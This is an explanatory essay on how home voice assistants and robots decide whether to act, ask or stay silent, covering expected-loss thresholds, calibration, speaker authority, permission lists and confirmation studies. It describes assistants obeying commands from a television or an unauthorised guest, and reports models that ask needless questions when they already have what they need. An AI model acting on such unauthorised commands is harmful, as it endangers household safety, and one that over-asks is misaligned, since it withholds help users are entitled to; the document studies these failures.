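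Deciding whose losses count is harder. If a woman's partner dislikes the heat, turning the heater on by mistake bothers both of them. Doubling *W* from 4 to 8 to account for this raises the action threshold from 0.75 to 0.875. A manufacturer has different interests from the household. It may lose customers if the assistant asks too many questions, but the household bears most of the harm if a stranger walks in through an unlocked door. The arithmetic can't determine whose losses to include, so an assistant that follows the rule perfectly can still serve the wrong person.

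*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a similar rule to decide whether a robot should execute, question or refuse an instruction. Executing an unsafe instruction has the largest loss, 20. Refusing a clear instruction has a loss of 4, and asking about one has a loss of 1. Derner describes these losses as a preference, not an estimate. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it only if it is at least 95 per cent likely to be clear.

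Three small language models supplied the probabilities, each with and without a reasoning step. On 441 household instructions, the rule had an average loss of 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the models simply chose an action and 0.57 when they chose after being told the losses. In these tests and in others set in a factory and an office building, the rule carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. But it also carried out only 72 per cent of the clear household instructions at the first decision, compared with 92 per cent when the models simply chose an action.

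The comparison is biased towards the rule, because the scoring uses the same losses that the rule minimises. Derner therefore repeated it with ten other sets of losses, with the loss for an unsafe action, for example, ranging from 5 to 100. The rule still did better overall than the models' own choices on the household, factory and office building instructions. This is good evidence that such a rule can help even if its losses are only roughly right. But none of the losses came from people who would have to live with the robot. Every test item was also an instruction, so the result doesn't show how well the rule handles remarks that aren't requests.

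### When the probability is wrong

The rule also assumes that *p* is well calibrated, meaning that the system is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 0.9. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant error in the probability shifts the effective threshold by the same amount and raises the expected cost. They tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

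The same calibration error does far more harm with some devices than with others, so an assistant calibrated well enough to control a heater can be unfit to control an oven. Suppose its probabilities are always 0.05 too high. When it reports 0.75 for the heater, the true figure is 0.70, so acting has an expected loss of 1.2, against 1 for asking. When it reports 0.995 for the oven, the true figure is 0.945, and acting has an expected loss of 11.

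A claimed probability of 0.9995 is also almost impossible to check. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 2,000 unlockings are mistakes, a tester would need to see about 6,000 in a row without a mistake, which would take more than 16 years in a household that unlocks its door once a day. The door's threshold is therefore better understood as an instruction to always ask than as a target for the software.

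Good calibration in one setting may not carry over to another, as Derner found with a simpler version of his method. This version had a model classify each instruction ten times and turned the votes into a probability. One model, Gemma 4 without its reasoning step, gave the same answer all ten times for 98 per cent of the household instructions used to set up the method. Some of these unanimous answers were wrong, so the method learned to ask even when all ten votes were for "clear". On new household instructions this was defensible, because 38 of 199 unanimous "clear" verdicts were wrong. In the factory and the office building, all 42 were correct, so none of those questions was needed. An assistant calibrated on other people's homes could also ask needlessly or, more dangerously, act when it should ask.

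Asking a model to rate its confidence may not help. In the experiments by Pathak and Krishna, one model gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. Another always gave 100, even when its answer was that the cause could not be determined.

LookOut's manual mode suggests a safer way to get the numbers. In that mode it took no action by itself, but it could display a red tick when it would otherwise have acted. A home assistant could do something similar for its first few weeks, logging what it would have done with the heater and comparing the log with what people did themselves. This would give it a reasonable *p* for common remarks in that household, though not for rare ones or for the front door.

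### Keeping the comparison out of the model's hands

A language model with a good estimate of *p* may still fail to apply the rule. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer hard questions or abstain, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models answered almost everything even when the penalty was high. When the researchers instead applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, the results improved for all ten models on the hardest set of questions.

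Small models, which some designers prefer because they can run inside the home, have further problems. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), who include LookOut's designer, tested six of them on decisions with two possible errors. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. They also changed their probabilities when they knew the stakes, although the evidence was the same. When the researchers left out one or both of the losses, the models correctly identified what information they had in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases, so a household that forgot to enter a loss for its new oven might never find out. Training on such decisions reduced all three problems considerably.

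Newer models with a reasoning step seem better at using losses stated in a prompt. Outside the household tests, Derner found that his rule and a prompt stating the losses did not differ significantly in four of the six model set-ups, including all three with reasoning. Even so, there is little reason to leave the comparison to the model, because it takes only three short formulas. Ordinary software can calculate these correctly every time, and the household can then inspect and change the losses.

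### Why one fixed threshold is not enough

In their survey *Proactive Service Agents* (September 2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues examine when an assistant can decide using only the probability that the user needs something. They draw a straight line for each possible action, as in LookOut's rule, and show that the best action can change only where two lines cross. If the actions can be ordered so that each line rises at least as steeply as the one before, a higher probability never moves the choice to an earlier action. These results hold only while everything else about the actions stays the same. Tang, Cao and colleagues conclude that, in general, a fixed threshold on the probability of need is not guaranteed to be optimal.

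Suppose the heater's *W* is 2 in the kitchen and 12 in a room where a baby is asleep. With *k* = 1 and *D* = 0, the assistant should turn on the heater without asking only if *p* is above 0.5 in the kitchen or 0.92 in the baby's room. If a designer used the average *W* of 7 for both rooms, the threshold would be 0.86 in each. At a *p* of 0.7 the assistant would then ask needlessly in the kitchen, and at 0.9 it would turn on the heater in the baby's room when it should have asked.

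This is a serious objection to a robot that uses one threshold for every action, as the search and rescue robot with the medical kits did. It matters much less for LookOut's rule if the assistant recalculates the threshold from the current losses each time.

Instead of using a single probability, *PRISM* (2026) separates the chance that a user needs help from the chance that she would accept it. In the notation used here, offering help is better than staying silent when the chance of acceptance is above *W*/(*W* + *nM*), where *n* is the chance that she needs it. With the heater's losses, the threshold is 0.5 if she certainly needs heat and 0.8 if *n* is 0.25. A woman in a thick jumper might accept the heater coming on without needing it, and her acceptance alone is a poor reason to turn it on.

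The thresholds also depend on what else the assistant could do. Suppose it can raise the temperature by one degree instead of turning the heater fully on. If the loss from this is 0.8 when she doesn't want heat and 0.6 when she wants more, the expected loss is 0.8 − 0.2*p*, which is always less than the loss from asking a question. The assistant should then make the small change when *p* is between 0.19 and 0.84, turn the heater fully on above that, and never ask. LookOut did something similar when it opened a week of the calendar instead of guessing the day. If a designer can find a smaller or more easily reversed action, the assistant may not need to ask.

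Doing nothing is rarely final either. Tang and colleagues count the chance to observe more and act later as part of the value of staying silent. A speaker whose hint fails can usually ask again more plainly, so *M* should be small for an ordinary hint, which favours waiting before operating a lamp or heater. *M* should stay large for someone who may not be able to speak again.

The rule can give the wrong answer even when *p* is exactly right. If *p* covers only what the speaker wants, then *p* is 1 when a visiting child plainly wants the front door open. The expected loss from acting, (1 − *p*)*W*, is then zero, and the rule recommends unlocking the door. Including the right to ask in *p* helps, but if *M* is large enough, the rule can still recommend acting when permission is doubtful. Tang and colleagues instead remove every action that nobody has authorised before comparing the rest,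 and they do not let the assistant infer permission from how people behave. The assistant may still ask for permission, which in the child's case means asking an adult.

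## Voice assistants that hear the television: who is speaking and with what authority

In one hypothetical case from Latif and colleagues' *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, a television plays the words "Order more milk" and a voice assistant places the order. In another, a guest says "Unlock the door" and the assistant unlocks it. In both, the assistant recognizes every word correctly and picks the right tool, so better speech recognition would not help. It lacks a check on whether the words were meant for it and whether the speaker had the authority to give the order.

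Latif and colleagues propose that the language model only suggest an action, and that separate software then choose whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent. LookOut's rule covers all of these except waiting. LookOut received a whole email at once, but a voice assistant hears a sentence word by word and can act before the speaker finishes.

### Three conditions and their product

The choice depends on *p*, the probability that an authorised user intended the action. Three things have to be true together:

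1. The speaker was addressing the assistant.
2. The speaker was authorised to request this action.
3. The assistant recovered the words correctly.

Latif and colleagues estimate a probability for each condition and multiply the three to get *p*. Suppose someone in the hall says "Unlock the door", and the assistant estimates each probability at 0.95. Then *p* is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

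They derive their action threshold much as LookOut's rule does. With their example values, the threshold is 0.85 for an easily reversed action and 0.97 for an irreversible one. At 0.86, the assistant may turn on a lamp but should not unlock the door without asking. To reach 0.97, it would have to be slightly more than 99 per cent sure of each condition.

Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent once the assistant has taken the audio into account. This assumption can fail when one person talks over another, because the assistant is then more likely both to follow the wrong speaker and to mishear the words. If its errors tend to occur together, the product is too low. But *p* can't be higher than the lowest of the three probabilities, which is 0.95 here, or lower than 0.85, because three 5 per cent chances of error add up to at most 15 per cent. Even the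 upper limit is below 0.97, so the assistant should not unlock the door whether or not the conditions are independent.

The three conditions suit commands, where hearing the words correctly leaves little doubt about what the speaker wants. A hint needs a fourth condition, that the speaker means it as a request. If six in ten remarks like "It's cold in here", when addressed to the assistant, are requests for the heater, *p* falls from 0.86 to 0.51. At that probability, with the losses assumed earlier for a heater, the assistant should ask before turning it on.

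### Misheard answers and changed minds

Asking for confirmation may not be enough, because the assistant can also mishear the answer. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, warn that a test which adds noise only to the first instruction may miss failures caused by noisy replies. Suppose the assistant estimates an even chance that a resident wants the door unlocked, and it confuses "yes" and "no" one time in fifty. After it hears "yes", its estimate should rise to 98 per cent. That meets the threshold of 0.97, but not the threshold of 0.9995 that followed from the harsher losses assumed earlier for a front door. Asking the speaker also doesn't establish authority, since a guest who answers "Yes, unlock it" confirms his request without showing that he has permission to make it.

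Speakers also correct themselves. In an example from Ivry and colleagues, a user ordering a delivery says "fifty–sorry, fifteen", and the assistant places the order before it hears the second number. Under their scoring rules, an assistant that later cancels the order and sends a correct one still fails, because it should never have placed the first. The same standard makes sense for an assistant that opens a front door by mistake, even if it closes the door ten seconds later.

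Latif and colleagues therefore recommend late commitment, in which the assistant waits for the end of the utterance before a risky action but can carry out a harmless one at once. More generally, it should keep listening as long as the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the delay. In their simulation, speakers sometimes corrected themselves during a high-risk request, and an assistant that never waited acted on the uncorrected words in 38.6 per cent of these cases. Waiting before high-risk actions reduced this to 2.4 per cent and added an average of 0.44 seconds over all requests. The correction rates were invented, and Latif and colleagues say nobody has yet confirmed the benefit on recorded speech.

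Some recordings do show the problem. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 12 people recorded 100 requests with natural hesitations, and 21 of the scenarios included a self-correction. The table shows how five systems that directly process speech handled them.

| System | Tool calls made before the speaker finished | Success when speakers corrected themselves |
|---|---|---|
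| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 58.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 35.3% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 47.1% |
| Ultravox | 23.2% | 35.3% |
| Grok | 41.6% | 29.4% |

The systems that made fewer early calls tended to do better, but there are too few systems and recordings to show that this was the reason. An early call can also be harmless. An assistant can check whether the heater is on while someone is still talking, as long as it doesn't turn the heater on or off until they have finished. It can also speak while it waits. The system in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) says something like "Let me pull that up" and keeps listening while it speaks, so its later tool call is usually based on the complete request.

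A short wait also helps with hints. Someone who says "It's freezing in here" may add "Oh, the window's open" a moment later and get up to close it.

### Staying silent when someone else speaks

Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, tested whether models consider who is speaking. In each of 400 pairs of recordings, the same command came once from the person who had started the session and once, after a pause, from a more distant bystander. The model was supposed to obey the person who had started the session and ignore the bystander. The best of the six models stayed silent for only 14 per cent of the bystanders' commands. Another picked the right tool at least 96 per cent of the time when it was supposed to act, but stayed silent for only 1 per cent of the bystanders' commands.

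When a bystander gave commands not used in training, one model stayed silent 91 per cent of the time after training, up from 0. But the bystander in these recordings differed from the user in both voice and distance from the microphone. When the two were equally close, as people in a living room often are, the trained model stayed silent only 35 to 50 per cent of the time. A more balanced set of training examples raised this to between 66 and 83 per cent.

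People talking to themselves were a separate problem. Zhang, Hu and Sun recorded monologues that contained the words of a command but were plans, regrets, quotations or sarcasm. The best of the six models stayed silent for 69 per cent of them. The first stage of training raised the other model's rate of staying silent only from 50 to 52 per cent. A muttered complaint about the cold is probably closer to these monologues than to a bystander's clear command.

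Latif and colleagues tried their separate decision step on recordings from smart glasses, some with requests to the assistant and others with side talk (speech to somebody else).

| System | Acted on side talk | Carried out valid requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 41.2% | 88.4% |
| Model with the best prompt | 19.4% | 84.7% |
| Decision step, judging from a transcript whether the speech was for it | 21.6% | 83.0% |
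| Decision step, judging from the audio | 7.9% | 84.6% |

Comparing the last two rows suggests that much of the evidence is in how people speak, since side talk often uses the same words as a request. The last column assumes that every question gets a useful answer. If one in five does not, the final figure falls from 84.6 to 79.0 per cent.

The improvement also brought many interruptions. The versions of the decision step that judged from the audio asked a question in more than a third of the side-talk recordings. At that rate, a couple discussing the temperature at dinner would hear "Shall I turn the heating up?" about every third time they mentioned it. When the researchers tuned the system to ask less, it asked about 18 per cent of side talk but acted on 13 per cent, so the household would have fewer interruptions but more mistaken actions.

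### Whispering so that the machine won't answer

People who live with such an assistant may change how they talk to each other. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) analysed video of people near two machines that answered almost any speech they detected: Pepper, a humanoid robot in a French museum in 2022, and ChatGPT's voice mode on a phone in 2025.

At the museum, a visitor, Tom, leaned towards the robot Pepper and spoke up when he wanted it to hear. He turned away and lowered his voice to talk to his companion, Ana. Ana said quietly that the robot was not very smart. After Tom had said goodbye for the third time, Pepper took his "salut" as a greeting and said hello.

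In the second recording, Cédric, a beginner at the card game, asked the phone how many cards each player should get. His friend Guillaume answered by holding up three fingers and mouthing the number. When the phone said ten, another player questioned this under his breath, and Guillaume held up three fingers again. Rudaz and colleagues call such exchanges aside sequences. The players didn't try to hide their gestures from the phone's camera, and avoided only the sounds that would make it reply.

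In the third recording, Emma, who is visually impaired and had never used a voice assistant, asked it to read her the newspaper. Whenever she said "yes" or "okay" to show that she was following, the assistant stopped reading. After the fifth interruption, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, and she gave no more such signals in the remaining few minutes.

Three recordings can show that people whisper to avoid setting off an assistant, but not how often, and one of the card players was a researcher on the study. People would probably whisper less around an assistant that responds only to its name. Still, the recordings show that people have to change how they speak when a machine cannot tell whom they are addressing. If a woman has to whisper "It's cold in here" to her partner to keep the heater off, the assistant has made living at home slightly harder for her.

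A lowered voice and a turned head suggest that a remark is for someone else, so designers can use them as evidence. An assistant should not rely on these cues when a remark may be about an emergency, because someone who is struggling to breathe may also speak quietly with her face turned away.

### A known voice is not a permission

Of the three conditions, authorisation is the hardest to estimate from sound. Latif and colleagues substitute speaker recognition for it, assuming that anyone whose voice the owner has enrolled may request any of the actions. They acknowledge that this doesn't check whether the speaker has permission for a particular action. The table applies this substitute to a front door.

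| Speaker | Would the assistant recognise the voice? | May this person have the door unlocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult resident | Yes | Yes |
| Adult resident with a heavy cold | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Young child who lives there | Yes | No |
| Dog walker with permission for weekdays at noon | If enrolled | Only at that time |
| Recording of a resident | Perhaps | No |

Speaker recognition is reliable only in the first row, but it is still useful evidence because a stranger's voice is a good reason to be careful. In the one set of recordings where Latif and colleagues had samples of the user's voice, removing speaker recognition lowered the rate of correct silence from 66 to 52 per cent. But the bystanders in those recordings were further away, which may account for some of the difference.

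Speaker recognition is better suited to personalisation. *Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant that compares a voice with enrolled samples to tell which family member is speaking and separate that person's preferences from the household's. The speaker-identity tasks in OmniSmartHome likewise used the voice to find the speaker's room. Playing the wrong playlist or switching the wrong lamp is easier to accept than opening a door by mistake.

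A permission list separates who is speaking from what that person may authorise. In *μ-Bench* (2026), a test in which several people share one voice agent, each person registers a voice, a role and the tools they may authorise. In one scene, the bill organiser may have the agent look up a reservation, and the payer may have it split the bill. The server, a child and a second payer may authorise nothing, even though the second payer is an adult with a known voice and an obvious interest in the bill. Participants announce their own permissions aloud, which works for a test. At home, the list should come from the residents' settings, since a visitor can also say "I'm allowed to unlock the door".

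Lists go out of date, however, because the dog walker may leave the job or a resident may cancel a permission in a conversation the assistant did not hear. According to *Voice Agents* (2026), no available evaluation tests denied, outdated, ambiguous and withdrawn permissions together in spoken interaction while counting both unsafe actions and correct refusals.

### Four remarks about the cold

Suppose a woman says "It's freezing in here" to her partner on the sofa. If the chance that she was addressing the assistant is 0.1, *p* cannot be higher than 0.1, however clearly she spoke. With the values Latif and colleagues use in their experiments, asking a question is better than silence only if the chance that the speaker was addressing the assistant is above 0.2. They advise a higher threshold because questioning a bystander is intrusive. Since 0.1 is below either threshold, the assistant should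 say nothing.

A guest who tells the assistant "It's a bit chilly" is addressing it, but it doesn't recognise his voice. Under the example rules that Latif and colleagues give, it would stay silent, even if he only wanted a lamp turned on, because none of the rules allows an unrecognised speaker any request. That is too strict for a home with visitors. Residents could let anyone use the lamps and the fan, and keep the heating and the locks for themselves. *MSI-Bench* (2026) sets out what an assistant should do when someone asks for an action that another person controls. It should do exactly what that person has approved, decline if they have refused, and check with them first if they haven't decided. So the assistant should ask the host about the heating, preferably on the host's phone, because a guest who hints may not want the whole room to hear that he is cold.

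A child who says "I'm cold" in bed at night may have no authority over the heating, and speaker recognition is difficult with only two words. But the child may really be cold, so the assistant can leave the heater alone and tell a parent. Permission limits what a speaker can make the assistant do, but it should not stop the assistant from passing on what it heard. Likewise, if the child says "I want to go outside" at the front door, the assistant should leave the door alone and tell a parent.

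The hardest case is two residents who disagree. One says "Turn the heating up" and the other says "No, leave it, it's boiling." Both have authority and have spoken clearly to the assistant, so *p* is close to 1 for two incompatible actions. The formula accounts for whether an authorised user intended the action, but not for whether another authorised user objects.

An assistant may not notice the disagreement. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, give the example of one person asking "Should we order the new pasta?" and another saying "No, let's just get the usual." Voice assistants often take this for one person changing her mind. Five models responded appropriately to 19 to 24 per cent of 2,000 such interruptions. Telling one of them that several people were in the room raised its score only from 24 to 37 per cent, mainly because it then ignored the second speaker whether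 or not it should have. Training raised the score to 83 per cent, and to 60 per cent on recordings of real conversations. Late commitment makes telling speakers apart more important, because an assistant that waits for corrections will also hear more objections from other people and may mistake them for corrections.

Even if an assistant can tell the voices apart, it still has to decide whose request to follow. Lee and colleagues treat the first speaker as the main user, and count the second person's words only when they help with what the first wants. This is reasonable for a restaurant order, but in a shared home it would give control of the heating to whoever spoke first. Obeying the latest speaker is no better, since the two could keep reversing each other. The assistant could leave the heating as it is and say that they want different things, although that favours the person who is happy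 with the present temperature. A household can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on a range in advance. For example, either resident could set the heating anywhere from 19 to 21 degrees, but both would have to agree to go outside that range.

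## Asking first: from voicemail deletion to household robots

An assistant that can't tell what someone wants can ask, but it may mishear the answer too. It then has to decide whether to act on what it heard or ask again. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems* (2007), Jason Williams and Steve Young illustrate the problem with a telephone system that plays voicemail messages. After each message, the user wants to save or delete it, and the system can do either or ask her which she wants.

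### Save or delete

Each action earns a reward that depends on what the user wanted.

| Action | She wants to save | She wants to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | −1 | −1 |
| Save | +5 | −10 |
| Delete | −20 | +5 |

A wrong deletion loses twice as much as a wrong save, which makes sense because she can still delete a saved message later.

Before asking, the system puts the chance that she wants to save at 0.65. Its speech recogniser hears "save" correctly 80 per cent of the time and "delete" 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the system asks and hears "delete". By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants to delete rises from 0.35 to

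(0.7 × 0.35) / (0.7 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65) = 0.65.

Deleting now would lose 3.7 points on average, so the system should give up 1 point to ask again. If it hears "delete" a second time, the probability that she wants to delete the message rises to 0.87. Deleting then gains 1.7 points on average, slightly more than the system could expect from asking a third time. If it had heard "save" the first time, the probability that she wanted to save the message would have been 0.83, high enough that the system should have saved it at once.

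This difference comes partly from the starting estimate, which favoured saving, and partly from the rewards. If both wishes had been equally likely at the start, hearing "delete" once would have made the system 78 per cent sure of the user's wish, but deleting would have lost 0.6 points on average. Hearing "save" once would have made it only 73 per cent sure, but saving would have gained 0.9 points on average.

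LookOut's rule, as applied to the heater and the oven, treated an answer as settling the matter. In the voicemail example, an answer only changes the probability, and the system then chooses again between acting and asking. This works best if each mishearing is independent of the last. On a noisy line, the recogniser may make the same mistake twice, in which case the calculation gives the second answer too much weight. The example is also simpler than a hint because the user certainly wants one of two things, whereas someone who says "It's stuffy in here" may want nothing.

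### A set of plausible actions

A household robot can't list every possible wish in advance, and nobody has measured how often it misunderstands each one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help*. The method needs only a set of examples with known answers. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. As far as they knew, nobody had used the technique before for robots that plan with language models.

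In the KnowNo paper's example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

1. Before the robot starts work, the researchers collect 400 scenarios and label the right action in each.
2. For every scenario, a language model proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives its confidence in each.
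3. The researchers rank the scenarios by the model's confidence in the right action, from highest to lowest. If they will accept failure in 15 per cent of scenarios, they go to number 341, which is 0.85 × 401 rounded up. The confidence there becomes the cut-off.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches the cut-off.
5. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

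Suppose the cut-off is 0.12, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.7 and the metal bowl 0.2. Both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. A robot that always followed the highest score would have put the plastic bowl in without asking. That would have been right this time, but in other scenarios the right action has the second-highest score.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right action in at least 85 per cent of new scenarios. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter so that they can be 99 per cent confident that their particular 400 examples give this result. If people also answer the robot's questions correctly, it will choose the right action at least 85 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because a worse model leads to larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5,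 the robot still met the target but needed help 86 per cent of the time instead of 67.

They tried the method on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to someone's tastes and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The comparison method added options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reached a set level. The researchers chose that level so that both methods planned equally well.

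| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, comparison method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no questions | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, comparison method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no questions | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo's plans met both targets, which were 75 per cent for sorting and 85 per cent for the kitchen. But the robot completed only 76 per cent of the kitchen tasks, because its arm sometimes dropped things, which the guarantee does not cover. The robot also asked for help often, at least once in 92 per cent of the sorting trials.

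### When the home is different

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400 examples. Suppose a family calls its portable heater "the fan". When someone says "Put the fan on", the model gives the ceiling fan a confidence of 0.95 and the heater 0.03. Only the ceiling fan reaches the cut-off of 0.12, so the robot turns it on without asking. If half of this family's requests used private names like that, the robot could be wrong half the time without detecting the errors.

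Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples in the user's own home. In their experiments, labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for longer tasks. Collecting that many in a home could take much longer. A household that makes one remark a day about the temperature would need more than a year to produce 400, and by then its habits may have changed. The examples would also have to include remarks that needed no response, with "do nothing" among the options, so that the robot could learn whether to act as well as which action to choose.

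The guarantee is an average over all requests, which is a further problem for a home. A robot could make all its mistakes with the oven and still be right 85 per cent of the time. A designer could calibrate each device separately, but low error rates require many examples. To limit mistakes to one in 2,000, the rate required by the assumed losses for the front door, the method needs at least 1,999 examples of requests about the door. With fewer, it has to put every option in the set, so the robot always asks, which is reasonable for a front door.

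### What she wants, then how to help

KnowNo asks which action the person wants. In *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot instead decides separately whether to ask about the person's intent, such as getting ready for guests, and about the task, such as fetching the cups. It guesses the intent and decides whether to ask about it, then works out the task and decides whether to ask about that. It also keeps a record of earlier days and can ask only a limited number of questions.

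The order suits hints well. When someone says "It's stuffy in here", an assistant can first find out whether she wants something done about the air, and then whether she prefers the fan or the window.

The main version of PACT learns from rewards. In the table, *c* is the penalty for asking a question, and a question counts as needed if the robot would have made a mistake without it.

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
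|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| Act without asking | −1 | 1 |

If *r* is the probability that a question is needed, asking has an expected reward of *r* − *c* and acting has one of 1 − 2*r*, so asking is better when *r* is above (1 + *c*)/3. Even if questions had no penalty, the robot would learn from these rewards to act whenever its chance of being wrong was below one-third. The rewards are the same for every action, and although that threshold may be fine for fetching cups, it would be reckless for operating a lock.

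He and colleagues tested PACT in five simulated homes with ten simulated people, whose routines continued from day to day. The versions that could ask questions generally understood intents and tasks better than a robot that never asked. Asking more questions did not always make the robot more helpful. A version that followed two written examples of when to ask was among the most accurate at tasks, but it asked the most. The version trained on the rewards above often asked many questions early on and fewer as it learned about the person, and its accuracy was good throughout. The simulated people always answered truthfully and never grew tired of being asked.

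The study's summary score divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that asked one question at every step and was always right would score 0.5. One that never asked and was right 60 per cent of the time would score higher, at 0.6, even though few people would trust it with a task such as using the oven.

### When the answer would change nothing

An assistant can be unsure what someone wants and still have no reason to ask. If a user would be equally happy with the heating at 20 or 21 degrees, asking which she prefers won't help the assistant make a better choice. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built REVOIR, a system based on this idea. It makes several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each question it might ask,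 it simulates the user's answers and works out how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking and answering.

They tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, such as preparing an omelette for a user with unstated preferences like "use non-dairy milk", and measured the share of preferences that the finished meal satisfied. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59 per cent for the users in the examples and 56 per cent for new users. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked, which suggests that it made better use of the answers. Without the examples, it roughly matched that system while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

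REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of a question that helps only in combination with another. Its users were also simulated by language models. In a separate test with written questions, human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is good, but real people might still respond differently.

In that separate test, REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the user could correct it afterwards. With one small model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when correction was possible. A home assistant could use the same policy for a lamp, because the user can fix most of the damage by saying "No, the other one", but a correction can't undo a dinner burnt in the oven. A designer should therefore not let the assistant ask less when a correction can't restore the earlier state.

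### Naming the plan and waiting for a yes

A robot can also propose an action itself and wait for confirmation, a safeguard found in AI companies' written rules for software agents. In *ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025), nine people packed three lunch bags with a robot arm while making the sandwiches themselves. Each participant first typed a goal and taught the robot commands such as "pack". After each action, the robot displayed its next plan, asked something like "Should I pack the Skittles next?", and waited for the person to agree.

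The participants took an average of 11.6 minutes with ProVox, compared with 19.0 minutes with a similar robot that acted only on their instructions. These times leave out ProVox's set-up, which averaged 5.6 minutes. Including it raises the ProVox time to 17.2 minutes and reduces the saving from 39 per cent to 9. The set-up happens only once, so at these rates the total time saved would exceed the set-up time during the third bag.

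The comparison shows that people can work quickly with a robot that proposes each step, but not whether the confirmations made them faster, because ProVox also had the personal set-up and neither robot acted on its own guesses. Participants found ProVox significantly easier to use and more helpful. They also tended to trust it more, but with nine people this difference could be due to chance.

Because the question names the action, the person can spot a mistake before anything moves. Someone who hinted can also say that she wanted nothing. This works only if the question includes every detail that matters. "Shall I turn on the oven?" leaves out the temperature, so she may say yes without knowing that the assistant has chosen 250 degrees.

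### How many confirmations?

Asking for confirmation twice should catch more mistakes than asking once, but it also delays the action and gives the person another chance to slip up. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) calculates the best number of confirmations. It designs a robot that tries to keep people able to reach many different goals. Such a robot has a reason to delay an irreversible action, because people can't change their minds once it is done.

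In their model, a person wants A or B and chooses the wrong one with probability *ε* at each step. She gives an order and then confirms it *k* − 1 times. If all *k* answers agree, the robot obeys. If not, they start again. Each step that passes multiplies the value of reaching her goal by *γ*, which is just under 1 if she is only slightly impatient. The best *k* is the one that maximises

*γ*ᵏ(1 − *ε*)ᵏ / (1 − *γ*ᵏ(1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ − *ε*ᵏ)).

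The numerator covers the case where all her answers are right, and the denominator accounts for starting again. The results below are for an error rate of 10 per cent and a *γ* of 0.99.

| Times the robot asks back | Value of the formula | Chance of the wrong action | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.14% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.02% | 6.1 |

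It is best for the assistant to ask for confirmation once. Asking a second time prevents most of the remaining mistakes, but there are too few of them to justify the delay.

This result assumes that a wrong action only fails to achieve what she wanted. In a home, it may also do harm. By the same calculation, it is better to ask twice if the harm is more than about half the value of the right action, and three times if it is more than about 15 times that value. The exact numbers matter less than the assumption that each answer is an independent check. If someone says yes to everything, asking her three times is no safer than asking once.

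### Needless questions and habitual yeses

The threshold for acting used a single number for the nuisance of a question. In a home, that number would vary a great deal. Someone kneading dough can say yes without stopping, but a question spoken aloud at night may wake the baby. Asking aloud is also an action in the room, because other people hear it.

Recent language models sometimes ask when they don't need to. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, gave models 4,320 written tasks, such as choosing a flat for a group. In some, one person's preference was missing but the same flat was best either way, so the model should choose it. In others, the missing preference decided the matter, or no flat met the requirements. GPT-6 Astra made 303 wrong decisions (14 per cent) in the half of the tasks where it already had what it needed to act, and 18 (less than 1 per cent) in the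 other half. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

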